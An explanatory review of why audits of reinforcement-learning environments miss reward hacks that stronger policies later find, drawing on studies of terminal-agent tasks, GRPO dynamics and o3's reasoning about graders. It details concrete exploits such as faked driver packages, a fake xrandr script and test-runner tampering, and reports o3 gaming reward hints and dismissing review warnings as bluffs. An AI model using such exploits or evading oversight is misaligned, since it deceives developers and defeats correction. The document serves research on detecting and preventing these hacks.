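# Why audits of reinforcement-learning environments miss exploits that stronger policies find

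## What a pre-use audit does and where the capability gap arises

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and the training algorithm makes whatever the model did in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models use this method for work that a computer can check, such as fixing a bug or setting up a server. They package each task as an *environment*, which consists of the instructions, a workspace in which the model can act, and a *verifier*, the program or model that assigns a reward to each attempt. The model being trained is the *policy*, and one complete attempt is a *rollout*.

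A verifier mostly checks evidence of the work because it cannot check the work itself. If a policy can produce the evidence without doing the work, the environment contains an *exploit*, and a policy that earns reward this way is *reward hacking*. Training then reinforces the exploit just as it would have reinforced doing the task. Developers therefore attack their own environments before a run to find exploits and close them. This search is a *pre-use audit*, and the script or model that carries out the attacks is the *probe*. But the audit happens before training has produced the final policy, which is normally the strongest attacker the environment will face in that run.

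### A virtual display and three fakes

SETA is a public collection of 4,567 environments for terminal agents, meaning language models that work by typing commands into a Linux terminal. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SETA*, describe what each one contains: a page of instructions, a recipe for building the workspace, a suite of tests, a script with a reference solution and a configuration file. The test suite is the verifier. Its reward has a simple form:

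reward = (tests passed ÷ total tests) + 0.2 if every test passes

A rollout that passes four of eight tests earns 0.5, and one that passes all eight earns 1.2. The training algorithm has the policy attempt the same task several times, compares each rollout's score with the group's average, and reinforces the rollouts that score above it. If one rollout in a group of sixteen passes the tests and the other fifteen score zero, the algorithm reinforces only that one, whether it completed the task or passed the tests without doing so.

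In SETA task 1219, the agent must set up a virtual display on a server that has no monitor. The server runs automatic software tests that open a browser and take screenshots at three screen sizes. The agent must install and configure a dummy driver for X11, the system that draws windows on Linux, so that the command `xrandr` lists all three sizes.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways agents earned the reward without a display. One was to build empty software packages with the names of the required driver and tools, so that the package manager listed them as installed. Another was to start a dummy process named after a real display server and write the marker files that made the startup script look successful. The third was to replace `xrandr` with a short script that prints the three sizes. A browser would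 have had nothing to draw on in any of these cases. The exploits work independently, so testing that `xrandr` is genuine leaves the other two open, as Zhong and colleagues note.

They call a verifier hackable when some agent could get the full reward from it without really doing what the task asks. The definition does not depend on which agent is tested, so the display task was hackable before anyone attacked it and would have remained so if every attack had failed. An audit can therefore prove that an environment has an exploit, but a clean result only shows that this probe found none in this many tries. The definition also covers only full reward. Under SETA's partial credit, a policy that fakes half the tests earns half the marks, and an audit that counts only full marks will miss it.

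### From attack to repair

An audit starts with an attack, in which the probe receives the task's instructions and an order to earn the reward without doing the task. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) attached such an order to tasks from SETA and four other collections, tried several models and wordings, and then made more attempts on the tasks that had been exploited at least once. The order is a form of *elicitation*, prompting or training a model so that it shows what it is able to do. Without the order, a model may simply solve the task, and the audit would then measure *propensity*, how often the model uses an exploit when nobody asks it to. The two-round design saves a lot of computing, but a task that no model exploited in the light first round was never tested in the heavier second one.

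Audits vary in how much help they give the probe. In an *unhinted* attack, the probe gets only the task, the workspace and an instruction to cheat. A *hinted* attack adds descriptions of known exploits, and a *verifier-aware* attack shows the probe the verifier's source code. A policy in training normally can't see that code, but auditors may show it to the probe to compensate for the probe being a weaker attacker. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, which can be calculated per attempt or per task, and the two are easy to confuse. If a probe makes three attempts at each of ten tasks and succeeds once on every task, the rate is 33% per attempt and 100% per task.

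A successful attack still has to be confirmed, because the probe may have solved the task legitimately. For terminal tasks, another language model usually checks this by reading the log of the attempt. Bercovich and colleagues had their model sort attempts into serious exploits, minor hacks, honest solutions and attempts that earned nothing. On the display task, the log is nearly enough to confirm an exploit, because it shows a script that prints three lines of text instead of configuring a driver.

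Exploits are less obvious in code repair. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, confirms them by running them. A model writes a small program that calls the changed code on six to twelve inputs, and Rajan runs that program on both the attacker's patch and the reference fix. The patch counts as an exploit only if it behaves differently from the reference on some input. This check is needed because when the correct fix is short, it is often the shortest patch that passes the tests, and an attacker will submit it labelled as a cheat. However, different behaviour isn't always wrong, since a bug report may not specify the order or format of an output. Rajan separately marks the inputs that the bug report describes, which helps, but somebody still has to judge whether a difference matters.

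The next step is repair, or *hardening*, which changes the environment so that the exploit no longer earns reward. For the display task, a narrow repair would check that `xrandr` is the genuine program. A better one would open a browser on the display and measure the screenshot. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first move the verifier into a separate sandbox and copy across only a listed set of files, so that the agent cannot tamper with the tests directly. This suits tasks that end in a file but is more awkward for a display, which is a running service. A few verifiers cannot be repaired. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a task that requires overwriting a file several times before deleting it. Inside the task's container, secure erasure and ordinary deletion leave the same observable state.

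A verifier could stop every fake by rejecting every submission, so the last step is to check that honest solutions still pass. Zeng and colleagues use three checks. A reviewing model looks for repairs that weaken the tests or change the task's meaning, the system replays stored honest solutions against the new verifier, and a fresh agent attempts the original task without seeing the reference or the source code. The fresh attempt is needed because stored solutions cover only approaches already taken. If the repaired display task requires a configuration file at one particular path, for example, stored solutions that all use that path will pass, but an equally good solution that uses another will fail. Rajan requires only that a new test pass on the reference fix and fail on the exploit.

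The attack then starts again because the repair has changed the environment. Zeng and colleagues attack after every accepted repair, for up to fifteen rounds.

### The probes and why developers use them

Scripted probes take the least thought and computing. Shen and colleagues run two on every SETA task they generate. The first submits nothing and must fail every test. The second runs the reference solution, which must pass every test; this is more a check on the verifier than an attack. Both rule out gross faults, but neither tests anything between doing nothing and doing the task properly. The display task could therefore pass both checks and still accept all three fakes, because an empty workspace has no `xrandr` output and the reference solution has the right one.

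A script can also try a list of known exploits. Zeng and colleagues collected eight for terminal tasks from public reports. One installs a counterfeit Python launcher that reports every test as passed. Another leaves a process running in the background until the test script appears, then swaps the script for one that writes a passing score. They gave the list to a model as hints, though fixed scripts could carry out much the same exploits. All eight target the software that runs the tests, which many tasks share, so the list is easy to reuse. But it doesn't cover exploits specific to one task, such as the empty packages named after a display driver, which an auditor would have to read the task to think of.

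A prompted model adds the ability to read the task. Developers often choose a model well below the strongest available, usually because of cost. Zeng and colleagues estimate that attacking and repairing 155 SETA tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna, one of the weaker models in its family, cost about $256 in model calls, or $1.65 a task, excluding some unmetered calls for judging and review. Attacks alone can cost far less. Rajan paid $1.43 for 127 attack patches on 50 coding tasks.

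These sums are small, so cost is a weaker reason than it first looks. Auditing all 4,567 SETA environments at $1.65 each would cost roughly $7,500. Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) puts the reinforcement learning of its larger model at $2.6 million, so even an auditor ten times as expensive would add little to the cost of a run that size. Speed probably matters more. Each attack is a full working session at a terminal, the rounds of attack and repair on a given task must run in sequence, and every change to an environment requires another check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them.

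An earlier *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the policy from some point in training, is the available model most similar to the policy that will eventually face the environment. Zhong and colleagues argue that models of the same generation, with similar data and abilities, tend to find similar attacks, so a checkpoint should miss less of what the policy would find than an unrelated model of equal strength. Checkpoints are also readily available. Before training, Shen and colleagues already run the model on their environments to see whether the tasks are too easy or too hard, and a developer could check the same rollouts for cheating. However, these rollouts would show only what the checkpoint does unprompted, so the developer has to tell it to cheat to learn what it can do.

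Auditors can also train a policy to look for exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) does this before the main training begins, by training a "hacker" policy against a frozen reward model, which scores answers by learned human preferences. This resembles the real policy's training more closely than prompting does, but it requires a separate training run.

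### Where the gap opens

The *capability gap* is the difference between the exploits the probe can find and carry out and those the end-of-training policy can. Both abilities matter, because a weak model might think of faking a package but fail to build one that the package manager accepts.

Part of the capability gap arises during training, as the policy improves. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a sample of SETA environments, and its average score on a separate set of terminal tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, rose from 3.1% to 10.7%. The larger model in *MiMo-V2.6* rose from 58.4 to 72.6 on a software-engineering benchmark during its training. These benchmarks are meant to measure honest work, but that work uses many of the same skills as exploiting an environment. For example, someone who can install a display driver properly knows most of what is needed to fake one.

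The rest of the capability gap arises because environments stay in use after they are audited. Shen and colleagues also used SETA to train DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 40% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 before training on any SETA tasks. An audit designed for a model as capable as Qwen3-8B would have been out of date for DeepSeek-V4-Flash from the start of its training. Someone who audits a public environment today cannot test it against the models that other people will train on it next year.

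Some developers keep auditing during the training run. The training report *Avalon-M1* (2026) says "the real test" of its environments came after the pre-launch audits, when increasingly capable agents were pursuing the reward. But training may already have reinforced an exploit by the time it appears in the policy's rollouts, so a good audit before the run is still useful.

How much the gap matters depends on two empirical questions: whether stronger policies hack more, and whether a stronger auditor finds the exploits those policies would find. Stronger policies can presumably find more exploits, but they can also complete more tasks legitimately, so their ability to hack could easily rise while their propensity to hack falls. As for the auditor, even the best model available at audit time is not the end-of-training policy. It may come from another developer and have different tendencies,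 and it will have had only a handful of attempts at each task, while training may allow the policy many more. For example, three fakes of the virtual display are on record. A stronger auditor might find a fourth, but that would not show whether a trained policy would have used it.

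## Theory: how a weaker probe comes to miss an exploit

Suppose there is a fourth way to fake the virtual display, and a probe finds it and carries it out with probability p on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all n miss it is (1 − p)^n. A training run of N rollouts at the same level of skill would produce N × p successes on average. Each success earns reward, which makes the next one more likely.

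If an attacker succeeds with an exploit once in 10,000 attempts on average, an audit of 100 attempts will miss the exploit 99% of the time. A million rollouts by the same attacker will produce about 100 successes. The auditor would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once. An audit of 100 failed attempts is good evidence only against exploits with a success rate above roughly 3%.

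These numbers hold only if every rollout is a chance to use the exploit, which often isn't true. If a run spreads a million rollouts evenly over the 4,567 SETA environments, each environment gets about 220. At p = 0.0001, the run would probably never find a fourth fake of the display either. If the exploit is in test software that all the environments share, the policy can use it anywhere, but the auditor gets more chances too. With 100 attempts on each environment, the auditor makes 456,700 in total, enough for about 46 successes. So a shortage of attempts explains a miss best when the auditor attacks only a sample of the environments, or when the run returns to the same tasks many times.

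### A more reliable attacker

The probability p also depends on the attacker's skill. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and fails if any one of them fails. An attacker that gets each step right half the time succeeds with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. At 90% per step, the probability is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The weaker attacker has about a 91% chance of missing the exploit in a hundred attempts, while the stronger one has about a 1% chance of missing it in ten. An attacker that gets each step right 40% of the time succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts, which is the p of the earlier example. Going from 40% to 90% per step raises the success rate more than 3,000-fold.

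Treating the steps as independent is a simplification. An agent that fails to build a fake package can read the error message and try again, which makes long exploits easier than the formula suggests. But failures can also share a cause. A model that never thinks of faking a package will fail every time, whether it is run 100 times or 10,000.

A probe's average success rate doesn't show how many exploits it can find. A probe might succeed on 1% of its attempts across 100 exploitable tasks. If its rate is 1% on each task, 100 attempts per task will expose about 63 of the exploits. If it always succeeds on one task and never on the other 99, the audit will find only one exploit, however long it runs.

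Training has a further advantage when the verifier gives partial credit, as SETA's does. If each step of the exploit makes another test pass, an attempt that completes two steps scores higher than one that completes none, and the algorithm reinforces those two steps. The policy can become reliable at the early steps before it has ever completed the whole exploit. A prompted probe does not learn from earlier attempts, so its chance of completing all ten steps stays at 0.1%.

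### Four causes of a missed exploit

A probe may miss an exploit because it could not carry out the exploit, because nothing led it to try, because it made too few attempts, or because it lacked the reinforcement that makes a rare success frequent. Only the first of these is a capability gap in the strict sense. A stronger model is the obvious remedy for that gap, but it would be an expensive fix for a badly worded prompt and might not work.

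| Probe | Inability | No inducement | Too few attempts | No reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Applies to every exploit its author left out | Does not apply | Does not apply, since repeats give the same result | Applies |
| Weaker model | Applies to exploits beyond its skill | Applies if it refuses or solves the task honestly | Usually applies to rare exploits | Applies unless auditors train it |
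| Earlier checkpoint | Applies to skills the policy gains later | Applies if auditors only read its ordinary rollouts | Usually applies to rare exploits | Applies to everything after the checkpoint |

A script can show that a verifier would accept a particular fake, but not whether a policy will ever produce it. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues tested the limits of such audits in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026). They trained a model with about 4 billion parameters to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked an action, by citing the features of the situation that determined the decision. There were 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to compute the true score of any explanation.

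Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues ran prepared explanations through several deliberately flawed verifiers, without using a model. One verifier checked only that the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so an explanation could pass by citing everything. In comparisons of two explanations, it scored the worse one higher 21% of the time. During training, the model padded its citations as the audit had predicted, and the flawed verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Across other models and training set-ups, however, the audit predicted the kind of failure better than its size. They conclude that policies exploit a verifier where it over-rewards behaviour they can reach. Testing prepared explanations doesn't measure what a policy can reach, and this audit caught padding because somebody had thought to include padded explanations.

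When auditors use an earlier checkpoint, inducement is the cause of a missed exploit that they can most easily overlook. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) compares how 200 checkpoints behaved in ordinary rollouts with how they responded to direct probes, all before sustained hacking had begun. Some checkpoints hacked in fewer than 5% of their rollouts but scored high on the probes, and 20 training steps later their hacking rate had reached 37%. Others already hacked in 15% to 30% of rollouts but scored low on the probes, and their rate reached only 25%. An auditor who read only the rollouts would have wrongly expected the second group to hack more later. However, 20 steps is a short forecast, and a checkpoint from late in a run is not available before the run starts.

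Auditors can partly separate the four causes by experiment. They can run the probe more times, then change the prompt, then train the probe to cheat, and see which change produces the exploit. Training makes the result harder to interpret because it can increase the probe's skill as well as its tendency to cheat, so a probe that finds the exploit after training may not have been able to find it before.

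### From a rare success to a habit

Much of the difference between an audit and a training run lies in what follows the first success. The algorithm that compares each rollout with its group is usually *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO. It gives each rollout an *advantage*, a number that sets how strongly training pushes the policy towards or away from what the rollout did. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, derive the advantage of a passing rollout when k of the K rollouts in a group pass and the rest fail:

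advantage = √[(K − 1)(K − k) ÷ (K × k)]

In a group of 16 rollouts, a single passing rollout gets an advantage of 3.75. If eight pass, each gets 0.97, and if fifteen pass, each gets 0.25. A rollout that passes through an exploit is therefore reinforced most strongly on a task where the policy almost always fails.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested the N × p calculation directly. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics problems with another language model as the verifier. Such verifiers sometimes accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. For each of 14 such fakes, they multiplied the number of responses in a training step (256) by the rate at which the starting policy produced the fake and the rate at which the verifier accepted it. They call this product the fake's *exposure*, which is N × p for a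 single step.

An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first to do so was the fake with the highest exposure. The verifier's acceptance rate alone identified this fake in only six of the 12. An auditor who knows everything that a verifier will wrongly accept may therefore still misjudge which exploit the policy will learn, because that also depends on the policy's own tendencies, and a different model used as a probe will have different ones.

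These experiments also show that N × p successes may not be enough for an exploit to take hold. No fake with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps of a run, and those that did take hold did so only after 234 to 804 rewarded responses. At p = 0.0001, a step of 256 responses yields an exposure of about 0.026, roughly 75 times below that threshold. A policy might therefore never learn an exploit from a hundred successes scattered over a million rollouts. But exploits with lower exposure took hold later, roughly in proportion, so the threshold may partly reflect the length of the runs. If that pattern held far beyond the range Lyu and colleagues tested, an exploit this rare would need at least several thousand steps to take hold.

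Before fine-tuning, their starting model produced the fakes in only 19 of 174,760 responses. They had to fine-tune it to produce them more often, and the control runs without this preparation showed no exploitation. Their results therefore predict which of several available exploits will spread, but are weaker evidence about how a policy first finds an exploit.

Exploits took hold only on hard problems, which the original model solved about 17% of the time, and never on problems it solved 76% of the time. On the hard problems, a successful fake was often the only response in its group to earn reward, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on the easier ones. This agrees with the formula from Li and colleagues. Greater capability could therefore hinder an exploit, if the policy learns to solve the hard tasks honestly before the exploit has spread.

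### Verifier errors and correction by audits

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a more general account of how exploits spread. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They divide the policy's responses into correct ones, hacks and rejected ones. Let a be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The share of correct responses is then a(1 − q). If a rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 40%, average reward goes up by a third but correct responses fall from 54% to 48%. In general, correctness falls whenever

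a × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of a)

Their main result is the condition for q to grow. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which a change to the model's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of correct responses, hacks and rejected responses respectively. The hacked share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The part that contains q, called *hack bias*, is never negative. For fixed directions it increases with q, so hacks that are already common tend to become more common. For a rare exploit, q is close to zero, so almost everything depends on the other part, called *leakage*. Leakage is positive when the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. That might happen if practice with a package manager helped a policy to fake packages even more than to install real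 ones.

The simplest case that Moya and colleagues analyze has one response of each type, each with its own parameter. In this case, the hacked share grows only if hacks are already more common than correct responses. A rare exploit would lose share on a task that the policy often solves honestly, but could gain share on one that the policy almost never solves. They don't claim that every neural network behaves this way, but the result is another reason to focus an audit's attempts on the tasks that the starting policy finds hardest.

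Their proofs assume a fixed verifier that either accepts or rejects each response and accepts every correct one. They also assume a fixed mix of tasks and training that follows the exact gradient in continuous time. The exact-gradient assumption matters most for missed exploits, because the exact gradient includes a contribution from every possible response, however unlikely, whereas a real run learns only from the rollouts it samples. The theory therefore describes how an exploit spreads but not the chance that a run finds it, which the miss formula covers.

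Moya and colleagues prove that a developer has no general guarantee of detecting a missed exploit from the training record. They consider two versions of a task with the same verifier, one in which every accepted response is correct and one in which some are hacks. Training never uses the definition of correctness, so both versions produce the same prompts, responses, rewards and parameter updates. A monitor with only this record cannot tell them apart, and a rising reward curve looks the same in both. Somebody who also knows the purpose of the task can distinguish them, as a reader of the log could with the fake `xrandr`.

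They then add audits during training that reveal whether accepted responses are correct. Their correction pushes down the probability of the hacks that these audits have found, after removing any part of the push that would slow the growth in acceptance. Because acceptance keeps growing at the same rate, whatever probability the correction takes from hacks goes to correct responses. If the correction outweighs the verifier's push towards hacks, hacks become rarer and correct responses more common. Under a further assumption about its strength throughout training, the hacked share at time t is at most

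e^(−λκt) × q(0) + [D ÷ (4λκ)] × (1 − e^(−λκt))

Here q(0) is the initial hacked share, λ is the strength the developer chooses, κ is a lower limit on how effectively the correction acts on hacks, and D is an upper limit on the verifier's push towards them. If that push persists, the bound allows some hacking to remain, though less as λ increases.

The guarantee requires the audits to cover every hack that the policy has any chance of producing, so it doesn't hold if one of those hacks is undiscovered. Partial coverage can still work if making the known hacks less likely also makes the unknown ones less likely. This seems plausible for two versions of the same trick, but less plausible for hacks as different as a counterfeit package and a tampered test script.

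In a small language-model experiment, Moya and colleagues had Qwen2-0.5B turn six digits into twelve by replacing each with a pair of digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that had those two digits right but an earlier digit wrong, so the model could hack the verifier by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of 16 responses, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, up from 69.5%, but only 2.2% were correct, down from 30.5%. With the correction, 97.2% of responses were correct when audits covered every accepted response, and 95.2% when they covered a random quarter of them.

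The experiment shows how quickly training can spread a hack, but the researchers had first taught the model to copy the hint. Hacks made up 56% of accepted responses at the start, and random audits will find a hack that common almost immediately. An exploit with p = 0.0001 would probably not have appeared in the 320 training responses.

The size of the penalty matters too. Li and colleagues note that scoring a caught hack as an ordinary failure may achieve little. If every pass in a group was a hack, all the rollouts end up with the same score and the algorithm learns nothing from them. They instead score a pass at 3.5, a failure at 0.5 and a caught hack at −2.5, which is as far below a failure as a pass is above it. They tested this penalty on programming problems where about a quarter of rollouts were initially hacks. When they audited the groups with the fewest passes first, hacking fell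 to near zero within about ten steps. When they audited groups in random order, the hacking rate was 36% to 52% late in training. Like any audit during training, this method can penalise a hack only after it appears.

### Forecasting from few attempts to many

If an auditor can't afford 30,000 attempts, it would help to estimate a small p without ever seeing a success. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do something close to this for harmful answers to users. Even a prompt that a model seems to handle safely has some small probability of producing the harmful answer. If the probabilities for n prompts are p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

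1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is one minus the miss formula, with a different p for each prompt. Most of the risk often comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probabilities. They take the ten highest in a small test set, transform each into −log(−log p), and fit a straight line against the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line predicts the highest probability in a much larger set. When they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

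An auditor could treat environments as the prompts and estimate how often the same probe would succeed across a larger collection of them. This would be harder than in most of the original experiments, which used the probability of one specific answer, taken directly from the model. An exploit that takes many commands has no single such answer, so the auditor would have to estimate each environment's p from repeated attempts. Jones and colleagues did this on a smaller scale, with 100 to 500 samples per prompt.

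The method cannot predict how a different model will perform. The line is fitted to one model and one source of prompts, and Jones and colleagues assume that the source stays the same. When they compared two Claude models as writers of attack prompts, they sampled from both, and the better attacker's line was higher and rose faster. They could not have predicted this from the weaker attacker's line alone, because the same success rate can arise in different ways. A rate of 0.1% could come from an exploit with ten steps that each succeed half the time, or from a guess that works once in a thousand attempts. A model that was more reliable at each step would complete the ten-step exploit far more often, but it might be no better at the guess.

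*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) shows that a smaller model's training runs can partly predict when a larger model will hack. It fits a simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and uses it to predict when hacks will make up half the rollouts of a 4-billion-parameter model. For each task, the simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else, and how each batch of rollouts changes them. Its predictions for eight training set-ups had a median error of 11.3%, while estimates from five real runs of each set-up were off by 23.5%.

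They also found that a policy with a higher initial hacking rate did not always reach the halfway point sooner, because the order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per task affected the timing. This is compatible with the results on exposure, which compared exploits competing within the same run.

But the simulator needs rollouts from the larger model's own starting policy, and it covers only two loopholes, both of which Deng and colleagues already knew how to detect. The pattern that carried over from the small model to the large one was how a known hack spreads. The simulation would not include an exploit that only the large model could devise.

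## Training experiments: what appears as a policy grows stronger

Researchers test whether stronger policies use exploits that weaker ones do not by training policies of different strengths on the same flawed reward, called the *proxy reward*. They also score the policies with an accurate measure that training never uses, called the *true reward*. If the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls, the policy has probably found an exploit.

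### Two studies from 2022 that disagree about size

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks on each reward and varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. These were small networks that learned a single task, not language models.

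In one traffic task, the policy drives cars that join a highway from a ramp. Pan and colleagues wanted short commutes, but the proxy reward measured average speed. Smaller policies merged their cars, which slightly slowed the other traffic. Larger policies stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average speed, because far more cars were on the highway than on the ramp. It also raised the average commute, because the people on the ramp were stuck there.

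True reward fell for five of the nine rewards. For four of those, it fell abruptly once the policy passed a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. An auditor who tried only smaller policies would have seen cars merge properly and found nothing wrong. But stopping a car takes no skill, so the smaller policies probably didn't learn this exploit because training never led them to it. A script that parked every car on the ramp would have exposed it immediately.

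The experiments also made policies more capable by training them longer or giving them finer control, as well as by making them larger. One Riverraid reward, which isn't among the five, under-penalised jerky flying. Longer training on it first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward about the same, so a developer who watched only the proxy would have seen nothing unusual.

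Some flawed rewards did no harm. When Pan and colleagues rewarded the Riverraid policies for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger policies flew more skilfully and scored more points in the game. However, some of the policies found and exploited a simulator bug that Pan and colleagues had not planted. The bug holds the plane at the start of the level, where it survives without flying.

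Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found no comparable effect of size in language models. Their proxy reward came from a reward model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the people and supplied the true reward. They measured how far training had moved a policy by its KL divergence from the starting policy, which compares the probabilities that the two versions give to the same responses. If d is the square root of that divergence, the true reward during reinforcement learning followed

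true reward = d × (α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the runs. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Beyond that point, further training pleases the proxy and makes the answers worse. A larger reward model gave a smaller β, and therefore a later peak.

True reward peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between proxy and true reward was also almost the same. Gao and colleagues had thought that a larger policy might peak sooner, because it should be better at exploiting the proxy's errors. The larger policy gained less from training, as one would expect, since it started out better.

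Several things could explain why the two studies disagree. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and the fivefold difference between them is small next to the ranges that Pan and colleagues covered. Both of Gao's policies also wrote fluently from the start, so if longer answers fool the reward model, either policy can write them without first reaching some threshold of ability. Stopping on the ramp, by contrast, is a separate strategy that a policy either finds or doesn't. Gao and colleagues also compared policies at equal distance from their starting points, while Pan and colleagues compared them after training. This difference probably matters less, since the 6-billion-parameter policy had moved a shorter distance after the same number of steps.

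Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the formula might break down for models that could. Their result is therefore mildly reassuring about gradual drift towards whatever a reward model overrates, but it offers little evidence about exploits that take planning, such as faking a display driver.

A weaker policy may also hack differently from a stronger one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model, and found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Probing a verifier with a weak policy could therefore expose its crudest flaws but reveal little about the others.

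### Reward hints and reasoning about graders in o3

OpenAI's o3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers could read how it reasoned about the way a task would be scored. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* compares three versions of o3: an early and a late checkpoint from the reinforcement learning meant to raise its capabilities, and the released model. The task is to output a number. A field in the prompt contains a hint that an odd number earns the reward, which conflicts with the instructions. The *gaming rate* is how often the model follows the hint.

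The late checkpoint gamed more often than the other two under every wording of the instructions, although the wording also made a large difference. As training went on, the model followed the hint more often when the field was called "score" or "grade". It didn't follow the hint when the field was called "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just doing whatever the prompt drew attention to.

Another variant hid the hint in Brainfuck, an eight-symbol programming language that is notoriously hard to read. The late checkpoint decoded the hint by reasoning alone and then followed it. Warnings reduced the gaming rate, but the late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that this would be misaligned or that a human would review its reasoning. When warned of human review, it often reasoned that the threat was a bluff.

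Apart from the Brainfuck variant, these tests take almost no skill because the prompt reveals the exploit. They therefore measure the model's propensity to cheat, which rose between the early and late checkpoints. The lower rate in the released model probably reflects safety training that came after the late checkpoint. Discussing the results, one contributor called it an open question how far that training had removed the tendency and how far it had masked it, but was sure that some of it remained. A developer that audits with its latest released model may therefore be using a model less inclined to cheat than the policy it is about to train.

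In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed o3's written reasoning through part of its capability training, before any safety training. They use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about how a scenario is graded or monitored that goes beyond what the scenario describes. Metagaming became more common during this training, both on alignment tests and on hard engineering tasks. On the alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a scenario where the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also searched its workspace more often for a supposed grader.

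The model's vocabulary also shifted during training. It rarely wrote words like "watchers" or "scoreboard" early on, but later used them more, and more often to refer to something outside the scenario that was observing or scoring it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya noticed this only through extensive manual reading. An auditor who searched the logs for the terms an early checkpoint used for its grader would have missed the shift.

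But OpenAI also found that successful reward hacking across o3's training environments stayed very low over the same period. That finding leaves out any exploits that OpenAI's monitoring missed. Even so, it is a good reason not to use the gaming rate in a toy task to predict the rate in real environments. The policy reasoned more about its graders, but either it rarely tried to cheat them or the environments were hard to exploit.

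### When planted biases take hold

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, recorded the training step at which hacking began. They used tasks where a language model judges each answer against a rubric, and they planted a known bias in the reward. Their system, CHERRL, calculates it as

reward = clean score + 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature

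Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two sets of tasks: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench, which covers healthcare. Each run used one of four features: particular words, a warm tone, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed three-part format. One judge gave the clean score, and a second judge checked only for the feature.

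They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the reward was clearly higher than the clean score and the feature had become common among the top-scoring answers. Because any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

| Planted bias | Tasks | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio in first 60 steps | Success when asked for the feature |
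|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | HealthBench | 68 | 1.02 | 98.7% |
| Words | HealthBench | 91 | 0.91 | 100% |
| Words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 | 100% |
| Format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 | 66% |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 460 | 0.57 | 95% |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 | 95% |
| Tone | VerInstruct | Never | – | 98.7% |
| Format | HealthBench | Never | – | 66% |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in good answers than in poor ones before any hacking began. Features with low ratios generally took hold later. Wang and colleagues suggest that when training reinforces good answers, it also reinforces the features that accompany them, so a feature that appears mostly in poor answers gets little reinforcement this way. The pattern is based on six runs and isn't perfect, since the run with the highest ratio was the third to start hacking.

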